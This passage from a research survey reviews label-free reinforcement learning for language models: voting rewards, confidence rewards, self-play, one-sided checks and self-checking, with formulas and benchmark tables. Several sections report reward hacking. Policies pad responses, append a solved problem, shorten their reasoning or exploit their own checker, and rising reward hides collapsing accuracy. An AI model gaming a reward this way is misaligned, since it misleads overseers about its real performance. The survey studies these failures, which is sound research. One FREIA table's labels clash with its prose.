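Filtering questions by agreement has a similar limit. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that votes can amplify noise when agreement is weak, and proposes positive rewards only for answers that meet strict agreement criteria. This removes many accidental majorities but keeps questions on which the model consistently makes the same mistake. *SelectTTRL* (Li, Yue and Gao, 2026) ranks questions by a signal in the model's internal activations and trains only on the middle of the range, because the model has little left to learn from easy questions and can consistently give the same wrong answer to hard ones. The signal correlates with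 accuracy, but calibrating it requires correct and incorrect answers from a separate dataset, so the method still needs some labels.

### Adding a bonus for rare answers

Another way to address wrong majorities is to reward some disagreement. FREIA, which Huang and colleagues published in May 2026, combines the majority vote with a bonus for rare answers. The bonus counts for more when the model's answers are divided.

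FREIA first gives each distinct answer i a weight based on its share fᵢ of the rollouts:

wᵢ = fᵢ^α / Σ fₖ^α

A higher α concentrates the weight on the leading answer. Next, FREIA measures the group's confidence as C = 1 − H(w)/log M, where H(w) is the entropy of the weights and M is the number of distinct answers. C is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if all the weights are equal. The reward is then

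Rᵢ = C × vᵢ + (1 − C) × tanh(−log wᵢ)

where vᵢ is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the others. The second term is larger for rarer answers, and the tanh function keeps it between 0 and 1.

Applied to the eight-rollout example, the agreement rewards compare as follows:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority vote | EMPO | FREIA, α = 1 | FREIA, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
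| 13 (correct) | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

With α = 1, the rarest answer (4), which is wrong, earns the most, followed by the correct answer (7) and then the wrong majority answer (13). The order is the same with α = 2, the setting that Huang and colleagues prefer, with the correct answer slightly ahead of the majority answer.

The paper's worked example is more favourable because it has no rarer wrong answer that would receive a larger bonus. Five rollouts share a wrong answer and three share the correct one, and FREIA gives the wrong answer 0.41 and the correct one 0.72. But the formula depends only on the counts, so if the five had been right and the three wrong, the wrong answer would have received 0.72. Whether the bonus helps depends on how often the minority answer in a divided group is right, which can't be determined from the counts.

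FREIA also shrinks the positive advantages when a few rollouts have much higher rewards than the others, and shrinks the negative ones when a few have much lower rewards. This limits the influence of a single unusual rollout without judging whether it is correct.

FREIA's measured advantage over TTRL's majority vote is small. Huang and colleagues trained on the MATH dataset with eight rollouts per question and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct started at 33.2% and reached 38.5% with FREIA, 38.1% with TTRL and 38.3% with GRPO and gold labels. Two of the six benchmarks are AIME sets of 30 problems. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on its set and about 0.6 points of the average, which is more than FREIA's 0.4-point lead over TTRL. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, FREIA led by 30.1% to 29.5%, but the lead came from one extra problem on each AIME set, and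 TTRL had the higher average on the other four benchmarks. The largest model in these experiments had 3 billion parameters.

### Questions that don't suit a vote

Voting works best when a question has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones, because wrong answers then tend to differ from one another while correct ones match. Multiple-choice questions weaken this effect, because with four options even random guesses often agree. That may be one reason why TTRL's effect on GPQA scores ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9, far below most of its gains in mathematics. A lack of knowledge could also explain the result. Five of the six models started between 25% and 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the sixth, Qwen3-8B, started at 48.1% and gained the most.

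Counting votes requires a rule for deciding when two answers match, and free-form answers have no simple one. For general questions in subjects such as physics and economics, EMPO uses a second language model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge whether two final answers mean the same thing. This model is not given the correct answer, but its mistakes change the vote counts. Because it compares only final answers, the method still needs responses that end in a short conclusion.

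With this judge, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. GRPO with reference answers reached 54.5%. Without this training, the model reached 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples, so much of the improvement may have come from learning how to respond to the questions. For the 14-billion-parameter model, EMPO scored within a percentage point of GRPO.

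Running the answers can sometimes replace the judge in deciding whether they match. Huang and colleagues treat two SQL database queries as the same answer if they return the same results. On BIRD, a SQL benchmark, majority voting with this rule raised a 3-billion-parameter coding model's score from 43.6% to 56.0%, about the same as the 55.7% with gold labels. The method only works when the results are easy to compare.

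Errors are harder to fix when a question has several valid answers. If someone asks for a prime number in a given interval, the correct responses may split their votes among several primes, and a wrong answer can win with a small share. Even if a valid answer wins, majority voting penalizes the other valid ones. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem. In one of its tasks, a model sees the top view of blocks on a three-by-three grid and must propose a structure that would produce it. After TTRL, 99.9% of Qwen3-1.7B's proposals were valid, but over 27 attempts per problem it found only 9.1% of the valid structures on average. Qwen3-8B also found 9.1%. This is good enough for a user who needs any one valid structure, but it's a serious failure for a scientist who wants to know which explanations fit the data, and it doesn't show up in the accuracy figure.

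Rewarding more of the common answers reduced accuracy. Treating the two most common answers as correct and giving rarer answers larger rewards lowered the smaller model's accuracy on the block task from 99.9% to 22.1%. Using the three most common answers lowered it to zero. The additional rewarded answers included wrong ones as well as valid ones, because an answer's frequency doesn't distinguish a rare solution from a rare mistake.

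Zhang and colleagues therefore use the model's own checks to estimate whether each distinct answer is valid, and use frequency only to favour rarer answers that pass. On the block task, recovery rose to 28.4% for the smaller Qwen3 model and 57.1% for the larger one. On MACE-Math, which includes questions like the one about primes, recovery was 44.3%, compared with 34.4% for TTRL, but still below the untrained model's rate.

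## Rewarding a model's confidence

A confidence reward scores each response by how sure the model was of its tokens, using probabilities that the model already calculates as it writes. Unlike counting votes, it doesn't require a rule to compare final answers across several responses, so it can score programs and essays as well as numerical answers. But the reward depends only on how predictable the response was to the model, not on whether the response is correct or agrees with others.

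### Four measures of confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) introduced Intuitor, which rewards a quantity called self-certainty. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced two versions of EM-RL, one based on the entropy at each token and the other on the log-probability of the whole response. Other methods include RENT, which uses token entropy, and RLSC, which uses the probability of the whole response (He et al.).

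In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the response, yₜ is the token at position t, and pₜ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at that position.

| Reward | Method | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Intuitor | (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) |
| Negative token entropy | EM-RL, RENT | −Σₜ H(pₜ) |
| Log-probability | EM-RL | Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) |
| Sequence probability | RLSC | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) |

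The entropy H(pₜ) is zero when the model is certain of the next token. U is the uniform distribution over the V tokens of the vocabulary, and KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/V) Σᵥ log(V × pₜ(v)) is zero when every token is equally likely. Agarwal and colleagues add up the entropies and log-probabilities, as in the table, while He and colleagues divide both sums by T, which changes how responses rank by reward.

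The next table applies the formulas to a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a response of just the token A. A higher number means a higher reward in every column.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.51 | −0.64 | −0.22 | 0.80 |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.92 | −0.72 | −0.51 | 0.60 |

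Self-certainty is highest in the bottom row because it weights every token in the vocabulary equally and the model gives C a probability near zero. The other three measures are highest in the middle row, where the model most strongly favors A. Qwen2.5 models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so their self-certainty depends mainly on how low a probability they give to tokens they would never generate. As He and colleagues point out, a more probable response doesn't always have a higher self-certainty.

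If the model had sampled B in the middle row, the log-probability would have been −2.30 and the probability 0.10. Self-certainty and entropy would have stayed the same, since they are computed from the whole distribution and not from the sampled token.

Intuitor replaces the usual reward in the GRPO advantage formula with this score. Rewards of 0 and 1 give no signal when every rollout in a group has the same answer, but confidence scores are almost never exactly equal. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group of two rollouts with self-certainties of 20.01 and 20.02 gets advantages of −1 and +1. Training therefore keeps pushing the model towards more predictable wording, even on questions it always answers correctly.

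### Why a confident response can be wrong

Confidence rewards rely on models being more confident when they are right. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so the more confident of those responses must be more likely to be correct. Zhao and colleagues motivate Intuitor partly with the observation that models are less confident on difficult problems, but this is a difference between questions and is little help in GRPO. They also cite more relevant earlier work, in which self-certainty helped to pick good responses from several candidates. But Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, note that using such a score as a training reward assumes that it stays useful as the policy changes.

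A model that makes the same mistake in most of its attempts at a problem may well assign that mistake a high probability each time. A correct response can also get a lower reward because of its wording, since the model splits the probability of a single step among "so", "hence" and "therefore".

Agarwal and colleagues tested their rewards on a task where they expected confidence to be a poor guide. The model had to use what it knew about a person to predict whether a new statement would fit that person's values. EM-RL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 65.9% to at most 66.3%. A confidence reward can score this kind of text, but the score may be useless.

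### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, sampling seven responses per problem. They ran GRPO separately with rewards based on gold labels, votes and self-certainty. The table gives the accuracy in percent. LiveCodeBench tests the model on writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests it on predicting a program's output.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
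|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Gold labels | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Votes | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, self-certainty matches GRPO on mathematics, but training with gold labels scored 3.4 points higher on GSM8K and 2.4 points higher on MATH-500. Self-certainty was clearly better on the two programming benchmarks. After only ten updates, the self-certainty model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500, slightly more than at the end of training. The gold-label model had reached 75.8% and 59.6% by then, and it kept improving.

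The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, it produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts. Training provided no answers, so the model must already have had most of the mathematical ability needed to reach 71.1%.

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems, sampling four responses per problem. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 42.9% with the entropy reward and to 41.6% with the log-probability reward. Training with gold labels raised it to 42.1% with GRPO and 43.9% with RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. They stopped all these runs early based on validation results, so the scores don't show what longer training would have done.

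The same rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its average rose from 19.6% before training to 19.9% with the entropy reward and 20.5% with log-probability, compared with 25.6% after training with gold labels. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the Llama model lacked some of the reasoning habits that the Qwen models had from the start, which would make its confidence less reliable.

### Later comparisons with voting

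By 2026, researchers were testing confidence rewards and votes side by side, and votes usually did better. Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH and averaged their accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model | No training | Self-certainty | Votes | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
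| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 43.8% |

Huang and colleagues found larger gaps in their FREIA experiments. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, average accuracy was 3.3 points lower with self-certainty than with votes, and 2.4 points lower with an entropy reward. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it was between 2 and 3 points lower with either confidence reward than with votes.

The table from Lu and colleagues makes self-certainty look safer than it was because it reports each method's checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, and finding that checkpoint requires gold labels. When training continued, self-certainty kept rising on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct while accuracy on MATH fell to zero, so someone without labels who tracked only the reward would have thought the models were steadily improving.

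Lu and colleagues suspect that a response's average certainty hides uncertain passages. A model can raise the average by becoming even more certain where it was already certain, and they found that certainty did become more uneven within responses during training. Rewarding only the most certain tenth of tokens in each response produced fast gains and a steep later decline, while rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain and ended with a validation accuracy of about 60%.

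### Short answers and repetition

He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training on DAPO-17k and tuning the settings separately for each reward. All five eventually failed, but not in the same way:

- Sequence probability made the responses very short.
- Token entropy and log-probability, both averaged over the response, led to repetitive text.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

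The shortening follows from multiplication. Every factor in the sequence probability is at most 1, so an extra token can never raise the reward and nearly always lowers it. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.90, and another has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.95. The longer response is more confident at each step, but the shorter one gets a reward about 130 times as large:

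0.90¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.95³⁰⁰ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁷

GRPO rescales both rewards, so their tiny size doesn't weaken the update. In a group with one such short response and seven such long ones, the short response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each long one gets −0.38. Cutting out the reasoning is the easiest way for the policy to increase its reward.

The EM-RL formulas, as Agarwal et al. wrote them, also favour short responses, because each token adds a negative number or zero to the reward. In the same example, the log-probabilities add up to −10.5 for the short response and −15.4 for the long one. He et al. suggest that dividing by length would probably reduce this bias, and they did so in their own tests of the entropy and log-probability rewards.

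A policy can raise its average log-probability by adding tokens that are more predictable than the rest. For example, if a 200-token response has an average log-probability of −0.10 and the model then repeats itself for another 200 tokens at −0.01 each, the average rises to −0.055, although the response contains no new reasoning. Repetition also lowers average entropy, because a model that is copying its own earlier text gives almost all the probability to one token at each step.

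Self-certainty is also an average, so its formula doesn't prevent padding. Zhao and colleagues saw this when a frozen copy of the starting model calculated the score. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The problem didn't appear when the current policy calculated the score, and they concluded that updating the scorer prevents this kind of reward hacking. Lu and colleagues later showed that accuracy can still fall to zero with an updated scorer.

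He et al. attribute the slower decline under self-certainty to the way it pushes the policy away from a uniform distribution, which is less aggressive than maximizing probability directly. Self-certainty was also much less sensitive to mini-batch size than the other confidence rewards. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.2, which makes responses more varied, delayed collapse under the entropy and probability rewards but lowered accuracy under self-certainty.

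### Better formatting and weaker reasoning

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for both the early gains and the later losses. They trained several Qwen models on MATH with rewards based on self-certainty, average entropy and average log-probability. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below its starting point. But Qwen2.5-Math kept improving, which they attribute to its stronger knowledge of mathematics.

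For Qwen2.5-3B, they counted how many MATH-500 answers were correct and how many were also in the required format:

| Updates | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers. The two totals for 40 updates are swapped.)

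Over the first 20 updates, a grader that requires answers in a box would count 28 more correct answers, even though the model solved two fewer problems than before. The count would rise because shorter responses left the model room to finish and box its answer. By 40 updates there were no formatting errors left to fix, and the loss of 28 correct answers was visible.

Zhang and colleagues trace this loss to words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which a model uses to contradict its previous step or examine it further. The next token is often hard to predict at these points, so a reward for confidence discourages these words. A model that rarely writes "wait" is more likely to keep its first idea, even if it's wrong. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that all three of their rewards reduce the policy's entropy. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054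 to 0.034 over 80 training updates with self-certainty.

The evidence supports the formatting explanation better than the one about lost words. In Qwen2.5-3B, most of the drop in the use of these words came during the first 20 updates, when the number of correct answers hardly changed. Nobody in this study put the words back to see whether accuracy recovered.

Other experiments also suggest that the early gains involve little new knowledge. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reduces entropy directly, without reinforcement learning, and reports gains within about ten training steps, after which further reduction may harm reasoning. A later version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, obtains its gains from a single unlabeled example, which can't teach a model much mathematics. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the gains, because the paper includes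 a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on decontaminated data.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that these rewards help only models with high initial entropy. They blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved, and those with 0.44 or less hardly improved.

He et al. object that entropy doesn't predict when such training will work. They compared two base models, one Qwen and one Llama, with versions that had received further training. The base models started with higher entropy, yet their rewards were less accurate and they collapsed sooner. They therefore see falling entropy as a result of sharpening, in which probability concentrates on responses that were already likely, and not as the factor that determines whether training works.

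The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved, while He and colleagues looked mainly at how long training stayed stable. He and colleagues also used majority votes instead of confidence as the reward. A base model has more formatting errors to fix, so it can gain more at first and still collapse earlier. High initial entropy may therefore predict a quick improvement, but it doesn't indicate how long training will keep helping.

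### Confidence rewards for code

Confidence rewards suit code because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a simple vote that counts identical answers doesn't work. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 programming prompts. With the entropy reward, its average score on LeetCode and LiveCodeBench rose from 22.3% to 27.0%. With checked outputs, GRPO reached 25.4% and RLOO reached 27.5%.

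Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 3,200 programming problems with self-certainty as the reward, and the model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench. It had reached the same score after training on mathematics, so the gain probably didn't come from learning to program. In the outputs they examined for ten questions, the model first produced fewer invalid programs and later began to reason in ordinary language before writing code, and both habits could carry over from mathematics.

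*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four confidence rewards on LiveCodeBench and found the same trade-off as in mathematics. Reducing uncertainty helped early in training, but longer training risked reinforcing incorrect programs. The rewards also failed in different ways. The study recommends combining confidence with a small number of correct answers. It also calls for a measure of whether two programs do the same thing, which would make voting possible. Database queries can already be compared by their results, but for most other programs someone would first have to choose the inputs to compare them on.

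## Rewards from programs, unlabeled text and self-checks

Rewards can come from a program's output or the text of a document, which, unlike votes and confidence scores, don't depend on how sure the policy is. A model can also check its own finished answers, but then the checker changes whenever the policy does.

### Tasks that a model writes and an interpreter settles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to write small programming tasks, as the proposer, and to attempt them, as the solver. They supplied no questions or answers, only one starting example, a function that returns its input unchanged.

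Every task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program removes duplicates from a list and sorts what remains, so that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. The model practises three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** The solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** The solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input that produces it. Both [1, 3] and [3, 3, 1] are correct here, because the interpreter runs the program on the proposed input and compares only the outputs.
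- **Induction:** The solver sees a short description and half of the input-output pairs, and writes a program. The interpreter then tests the program on the hidden pairs as well.

Abduction tasks often have many valid answers. These would split a majority vote, but they cause no trouble for an interpreter.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different one.
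2. The interpreter runs the program twice. It discards the task if the program fails, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and its success rate s sets the proposer's reward.
4. The interpreter checks the solver's answers. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one in the right format −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1.
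5. One update trains both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, where GRPO would use the average for the same question.

The proposer receives a reward of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

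The table shows average accuracy in percent before and after training on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the mean of the two averages.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
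| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The three Qwen models gained most in mathematics, although they were trained only on programs. The larger models gained more. On tasks like those in training, the 7B and 14B models kept improving after 200 steps, while the 3B model levelled off. Models that other teams had trained on human-curated programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

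Some of the mathematics gain probably has little to do with self-play. When Zhao and colleagues started from the general Qwen2.5-7B instead of the coder version, the model's average mathematics score rose from 27.5% to 38.4%, but the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scores 37.0%.

The 7B coder model trained by self-play scored 50.4% overall, against 48.6% for the best comparable model trained on human-curated data, which used 57,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics, the model trained on curated data scored higher, at 41.6% against 39.1%. PRIME-Zero, which started from the same coder model and used 484,000 curated examples, reached 45.8% in mathematics, but its programming average fell to 37.2%. Self-play therefore gave more balanced results across the two subjects, while training on curated data gave higher mathematics scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, a method with curated data scored higher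 overall, at 20.5% against 19.2% for self-play.

An interpreter checks only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. The Llama model occasionally produced chains of thought that concerned the team enough to call for safety-aware training.

### Self-written questions settled by a vote

R-Zero, another self-play method from 2025, uses majority voting instead of an interpreter. A challenger writes questions, a solver answers each one many times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The challenger's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers match the pseudo-label, and it is reduced when the challenger repeats itself. The method works for any question with a short answer, including mathematics problems that nobody has turned into code.

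The success rate in *Absolute Zero* measures how often the solver's answers are correct, whereas R-Zero can measure only how often the solver's answers match each other. In R-Zero, a question that can be read two ways may split the answers evenly and earn the challenger a high reward.

Pseudo-labels can also become less accurate over successive rounds while agreement among the votes stays the same. Training on votes makes the solver more consistent, so the challenger has to find harder or less clear questions to bring agreement back to one half, and the majority answers to those questions may be wrong more often. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that solver performance can plateau or decline over rounds of unguided self-play, and warns that unreliable pseudo-labels can reinforce errors from one round to the next. Questions can also grow longer without becoming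 more useful, for instance when the challenger adds a story but no new mathematical constraint.

They compare the two kinds of self-play on the same starting models. The figures are average percent accuracies on nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| Starting model | No training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.8 | 47.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
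| OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base | 24.7 | 34.9 | 35.5 |

The interpreter's correct labels gave no clear advantage. Wei and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took the Absolute Zero figures from another paper, so differences of about one point are best treated as a tie. Voting may make up for its noisier labels by letting the solver practise on questions like those in the benchmarks, while an interpreter restricts it to programs. The comparison also covers only a limited amount of training, and wrong pseudo-labels do more damage the longer training lasts.

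Their own method, DiagEvo, adds a separate language model that compares a failed response with one that matches the pseudo-label and describes where the reasoning first diverged. The challenger then writes new questions about the most frequent mistakes. With a 4-billion-parameter diagnostician, the three models reached 53.5%, 57.4% and 41.9%. The diagnostician is already instruction-tuned, so DiagEvo gets help that R-Zero doesn't. DiagEvo also counts a weakness as mastered once the solver's answers to questions about it agree, so a mistake the solver makes every time would count as mastered too.

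In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) start from topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a question with an answer and a rationale, solves the question again without seeing that answer or rationale, and then solves a paraphrase of the question. It keeps the question only if all three answers match. It also discards questions that its current version already answers the same way every time.

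This method shows the answer and rationale to a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, instead of turning the answer into a reward. The student sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose by 10.2 points for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. Unlike a reward for matching the answer, the teacher can in principle disregard a bad one. But the filter still tests for agreement, so a misconception that persists through paraphrasing will pass it.

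### Checks that reject but can't confirm

A proof that passes a checker such as Lean is valid. If the checker rejects a proof, the statement may still be true. He et al. cite AlphaProof, which trained on millions of mathematical problems that software had translated into formal language. Even a valid proof may not solve the original problem, because the translation may have changed the statement.

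Most cheap checks have the opposite strength. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have errors that the tests don't reach. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how large this asymmetry is for Qwen3-4B before any reinforcement learning:

| Check and benchmark | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that it rejected |
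|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Public tests, TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Constraint checks, ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| The model's own review, OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The three figures of 100% follow from the design, because these checks test only conditions that every correct answer must meet. Ordinary GRPO would treat each accepted answer as correct, so on TACO almost two thirds of the programs it reinforced at the start would be wrong.

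The earlier modulo problem has a check of this kind. Since −11213141 is odd and 18 is even, the answer must be odd. In the group of eight rollouts, this check rejects the five that answered 4 and accepts the two that answered 13 and the one that answered 7. GRPO would give all three accepted rollouts an advantage of +1.29, including the one with the wrong answer, 7.

Negative-only policy optimization (NOPO) uses only the rejections. It lowers the probability of the five rejected rollouts and gives the accepted ones no direct reward. Two rules limit the effect:

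- The push against a rejected response weakens as the response becomes less likely than it was under a reference model, so training doesn't keep suppressing it.
- The whole group's update is multiplied by the share of accepted responses, which is 3/8 here. If the check rejects everything, the weight is zero, because the model would have no better response to move towards.

Xu and colleagues measured pass@16, which counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct. Qwen3-4B's average score over five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics rose from 46.9% to 48.9% with GRPO and to 52.9% with NOPO. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 44.9% to 48.3% with GRPO and to 52.1% with NOPO. Training with an entropy reward barely changed either model's average. Pass@16 favours methods that keep a model's answers varied, so these results don't show how much accuracy on a single attempt improved.

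The gains were smallest on OlympiadBench, at about two points or less, and GRPO scored slightly higher than NOPO there with the 8B model. The model's own review rejected only about one wrong answer in eight, which left NOPO with little to learn from. A one-sided check therefore needs to catch many errors as well as avoid false alarms.

### Predicting the next token of ordinary text

Two methods use an existing document as the answer key. In reinforcement pre-training (RPT), the model reasons before it predicts the next token, and it earns a reward if the prediction matches the document. RLP also has the model reason first, but it rewards the amount by which the reasoning improves the prediction. One way to write the reward is

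R = log p(next token | text, reasoning) − log p(next token | text)

Suppose a document reads "A bag holds 3 red and 5 blue marbles, so the chance of drawing a red one is 3/", and the next token is "8". Without reasoning, the model gives "8" a probability of 0.40. The table shows two possible lines of reasoning and uses natural logarithms.

| Reasoning | Prediction | Probability of "8" | RPT reward | RLP reward |
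|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are 3 + 5 = 8 marbles | 8 | 0.90 | 1 | +0.81 |
| There are 3 red for every 5 blue | 5 | 0.05 | 0 | −2.08 |

A confidence reward could favour the mistaken reasoning if that reasoning left the model very sure of "5". RLP also uses the model's own probabilities, but only the probability of the actual next token in the document, so becoming surer of any other token lowers the reward.

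Easy tokens contribute almost nothing to training. If the model already gives "8" a probability of 0.98, even perfect reasoning gets a reward of only 0.02 under RLP. Under RPT, every rollout would get a reward of 1, so GRPO would have no training signal.

The reward measures whether the model predicted what an author wrote, even if the author made a mistake. Many words in ordinary prose are also stylistic choices that reasoning can't determine. A laboratory would have to select the passages where reasoning helps, though it wouldn't need to label them.

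He and colleagues argue that such rewards can keep improving a model for longer than intrinsic ones, because new text keeps providing information after the model has gained all it can from what it already knew. They survey RPT and RLP but test neither, so they have no experiments of their own to support this part of their case for external rewards.

Other methods use text for more than next-token prediction. DuPO rewards a model if it can recover the original input from its own output, for example by translating a translation back into the source language. A model could earn this reward by copying the input, so the method needs some other way to prevent copying. Nemotron-CrossThink turns question-and-answer material from the web, in subjects such as law and physics, into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. People wrote these answers, though for other purposes, so the reward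 is close to ordinary RLVR with existing labels instead of purchased ones.

### The model as its own checker

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model might mark its own work more reliably than it solves problems. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 2, 3, 5 and 8, for example, 3 × 8 − 5 + 2 makes 21. The player has to search for such an expression but can check it with one line of arithmetic.

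They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and kept 1,000 for validation. After the model wrote a solution, they prompted it again to judge whether the solution was valid and used its true-or-false answer as the reward. For comparison, they also trained with a confidence reward (the average log-probability of the response) and with rewards from a program that graded every solution accurately.

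Both models reached higher validation accuracy with self-checks than with the confidence reward. Reward accuracy, measured against the program's verdicts, fell around step 200. The team attributes this drop to the policy trying to exploit the checker. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 0.5, and the share of truly correct solutions rose throughout.

A reward accuracy above 0.5 is, by itself, weak evidence that a checker is useful for training. If 40% of the policy's solutions are correct, a checker that approves 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones has a reward accuracy of 0.60. A checker that rejects everything has the same accuracy but provides no training signal. To be useful, the checker has to approve correct solutions more often than wrong ones for the same puzzle. The steady rise in truly correct solutions is better evidence that it did.

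The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two checking prompts. The prompt that failed listed four conditions, such as using each number exactly once. The more explicit prompt, which worked, gave similar conditions but also told the model not to look for its own solution and to reject an empty or non-mathematical answer immediately. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both prompts, rising from above 60% to over 80%. It started higher than the base model finished, so a model seems to need the ability to follow checking instructions before this training begins. Someone without labels would struggle to discover that they had picked the prompt that failed.

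He and colleagues count self-checking as an external reward, but their main argument for external rewards is that they are independent of the policy, which isn't true when the policy judges itself. Every update changes the checker along with the solver, and a false belief that leads the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes this failure in self-rewarding training, where a confidently wrong model can over-reward its own mistakes. It attributes the failure to noisy rewards that are too closely tied to the model's predictions, and to the model's tendency to over-reward wrong answers more than it under-rewards correct ones.

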